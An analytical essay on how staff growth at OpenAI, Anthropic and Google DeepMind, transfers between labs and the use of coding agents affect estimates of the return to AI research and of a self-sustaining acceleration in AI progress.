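A laboratory's hiring rate is its net growth rate plus its departure rate. OpenAI's headcount grew by 0.76 log points a year after November 2023. Adding departures of about 0.20 gives a hiring rate of about 0.96, so roughly one new employee in five replaced somebody who had left. At Anthropic, about one in ten did. A count of job offers or new profiles that ignores departures would therefore overstate growth more at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

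SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. It is unclear whether these ratios compare numbers of people or chances per person. OpenAI had about 1.8 times as many employees as Anthropic in March 2025. If the ratio of eight compares numbers of people, an OpenAI engineer was only about four and a half times as likely to move to Anthropic as an Anthropic engineer was to move to OpenAI. If it compares chances, about 14 engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way.

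Neither reading gives the number of people who moved, because eight to one could mean 80 people against ten or 800 against 100. The retention figures allow a rough guess for 2024. On the steady curves, OpenAI averaged about 1,250 employees that year and Google DeepMind about 4,200. At SignalFire's departure rates, about 770 people left the two companies. If a fifth of them went to Anthropic, which is close to the share of DeepMind's departing researchers and advanced engineers that Meta hired in the year to August 2026, they would have made up about 150 of Anthropic's roughly 700 hires. Without them, Anthropic would have grown from 300 people to about 790 instead of 940, or by 0.96 log points instead of 1.14.

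The one-fifth share comes from a different company and a different year, so the result could easily be off by a factor of two. It still suggests that hiring from the other two laboratories explains a noticeable part of Anthropic's growth, but that most of its new employees came from elsewhere. A frontier count should include those employees in full.

People who join from universities, startups or other technology companies add to frontier labor, but not all of them add to the world's AI research. A professor who joins OpenAI raises the frontier count by one without changing the total number of AI researchers. If the professor's papers were already helping the laboratories, some of that contribution ends when the papers stop. Ho and Whitfill note that their own estimate leaves out academic staff and computing power, which have probably grown more slowly than the laboratories' own. Because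 laboratories use a lot of academic work, including these would lower the growth of research effort and raise the estimated return.

Tadepalli puts growth in research and engineering staff across the sector at 23% a year, or 0.21 in log terms. Dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 by 0.21 gives a return above 4. This result deserves little weight because Tadepalli gives no source for the 23%, though that figure is of the same order as the 19% rise in authors at leading AI conferences in 2018. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of the return for language models rose from 0.96 to 1.89 when they measured research effort by the number of published papers instead of staff and computing power.

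Moves between labs can also affect progress without changing the total headcount at frontier labs. An engineer who leaves DeepMind for Anthropic brings years of knowledge about which experiments failed. Anthropic may then avoid repeating them, which can make research across the frontier more efficient.

### What the uncertainty does to the return

Tadepalli divides efficiency growth by staff growth:

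0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

A return above 1 is one of the model's two conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration. The return falls to 1 when staff growth reaches 0.92 log points, or 2.5x, a year. The baseline is 2.4x, which is 0.06 log points lower, and a slightly out-of-date headcount could produce that difference. At OpenAI, as calculated above, moving the last count by three months changes the growth rate by 0.07 log points.

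Tadepalli's own range for staff growth, 0.64 to 1.15, moves the return from 1.44 to 0.80. The range looks like a margin of error for a headcount trend, but Tadepalli built it another way. The upper end is Ho and Whitfill's combined growth of labor and computing power. It answers the question of what happens if experiments count as research effort, and it would be 1.15 even if every headcount were exact. The lower end has no data behind it. Tadepalli chose it so that the baseline is the same proportion above it as the upper end is above the baseline:

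0.86² / 1.15 = 0.64

That figure does not use any laboratory's records. The combined growth of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is 0.56, which falls outside the range and would give a return of 1.64. The simple average of the three is 0.81, which gives a return of 1.14, and OpenAI and Anthropic on their own give 1.00. The same counts can therefore produce a return anywhere from break-even to well above it, depending on whether an analyst includes Google DeepMind and how they weight it.

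A falling research share raises the return further. The table shows this effect for a share that falls by 0.1 log points a year (from 40% to about 36% in the first year) and for one that falls by 0.2 (from 40% to about 33%). At the upper end of the range, labor has a third of the weight, so the correction is a third as large.

| Growth of research effort before the correction | Constant share | Falling by 0.1 a year | Falling by 0.2 a year |
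| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.64 | 1.44 | 1.70 | 2.09 |
| 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.39 |
| 1.15 (labor and computing power) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The right-hand column shows the result if the share falls as fast as it did in the invented laboratory, from 60% to 40% in two years. There is little real evidence of a fall that fast. The job advertisements that Epoch AI studied suggest a decline at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic's technical share has fallen by only 0.09 log points in total, and DeepSeek's research and engineering share rose during 2024. A correction of around 0.1 a year seems a reasonable guess for OpenAI and Anthropic. It would raise Tadepalli's baseline return from 1.07 to about 1.2.

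The two growth rates in the ratio also cover different years. Tadepalli acknowledges that the staff figure mostly describes the period since late 2022, while the preferred measure of efficiency, the fall in computation needed to run a model at a fixed test score, covers April 2024 to November 2025. That measure is 1.17 log points a year and has half the weight in the combined efficiency figure of 0.92. The other half of the weight goes to three training-based estimates (0.99, 0.92 and 0.09), which mostly cover the decade after 2012. Dividing 1.17 by OpenAI's staff growth since November 2023, 0.76, matches the periods more closely and gives a return of 1.54. That result relies on a few open models and one company, but it shows that part of the apparent balance around 1 comes from mixing periods.

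Staff growth still matters less than efficiency growth in Tadepalli's results. Knowing staff growth exactly would remove 11% of the uncertainty about whether a self-sustaining acceleration occurs, compared with 45% for efficiency growth. These percentages come from 200,000 simulated combinations of the model's six inputs, 49% of which lead to an acceleration. Each percentage is how much less the yes-or-no outcome would vary, on average, if only that input were known.

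The return is efficiency growth divided by staff growth, so a 10% error in either changes it by about the same amount. Efficiency growth contributes more of the uncertainty because Tadepalli gives it a much wider range, from 0.42 to 2.02, which is almost a factor of five, compared with a factor of 1.8 for staff growth. The 11% is therefore only as reliable as the range for staff growth. With Tadepalli's range, staff growth accounts for about 15% of the variance in the logarithm of the efficiency return. If the lower end of that range were 0.40, the combined rate after allowing for Google's internal transfers, staff growth's share would rise to about 37%, still less than that of efficiency growth.

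Staff growth matters less for the model's second condition, which concerns how quickly AI takes over research tasks. The return in that condition is 3.45 at the baseline and varies from 2.6 to 4.6 across the range for staff growth. Staff would have to grow about 19-fold a year to push it below 1, so no plausible headcount error would change the outcome. Better staff data would help with the first condition instead.

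### When AI does part of the research

Some economists and AI researchers object that counting people is the wrong approach once AI systems do much of the work. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently doubled about every month. If that continued for a year, usage would grow about 4,000-fold while the number of employees roughly doubled. Spending on agents is not research output, and much of it may go on work that nobody would have paid a person to do. But a count of employees leaves out whatever the agents add to research effort.

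Cunningham and colleagues build this into their model, where better algorithms come from human labor and AI capabilities together. They also test for a self-sustaining acceleration based on how much AI helps engineers. They calculate that this acceleration requires each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Using speedups reported by engineers, they estimate that the actual gain per point has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising. This test avoids the headcount problem, but it depends on engineers reporting their own productivity accurately.

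Estimates of the return to research rely on years when people did nearly all of the research. Tadepalli notes in a footnote that research effort in those years grew at about the same rate as human research labor. An analyst can estimate the return from that period, then ask what happens when AI supplies the effort instead. An inaccurate count of research staff in 2023 would therefore still distort a forecast for 2030, even if no people were doing research by then.

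This reply is sound for 2023 and 2024 but gets weaker with every later year in the sample. Suppose human research staff grew by 0.86 log points a year for three years, and by the end AI systems added 30% to what the people could do alone. Total research effort then grew by

0.86 + ln(1.30)/3 = 0.95 log points per year

and the return falls from 1.07 to 0.97. The extra 30% is modest next to what the laboratories now report about their use of AI, yet it is enough to reverse the conclusion. Unlike a falling research share, it makes the return smaller, so the two errors partly offset each other when an analyst uses raw headcounts up to 2026.

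Ending the sample in 2024 would exclude most of the work done by agents, but it would leave only about two years of hiring since ChatGPT, so an error in the final headcount would distort the growth rate more. For OpenAI, the series also has no press count from 2024 or 2025. The analyst would have to interpolate the final figure from the March 2026 count, so the growth rate for the years before agents would depend on hiring that took place after they arrived.
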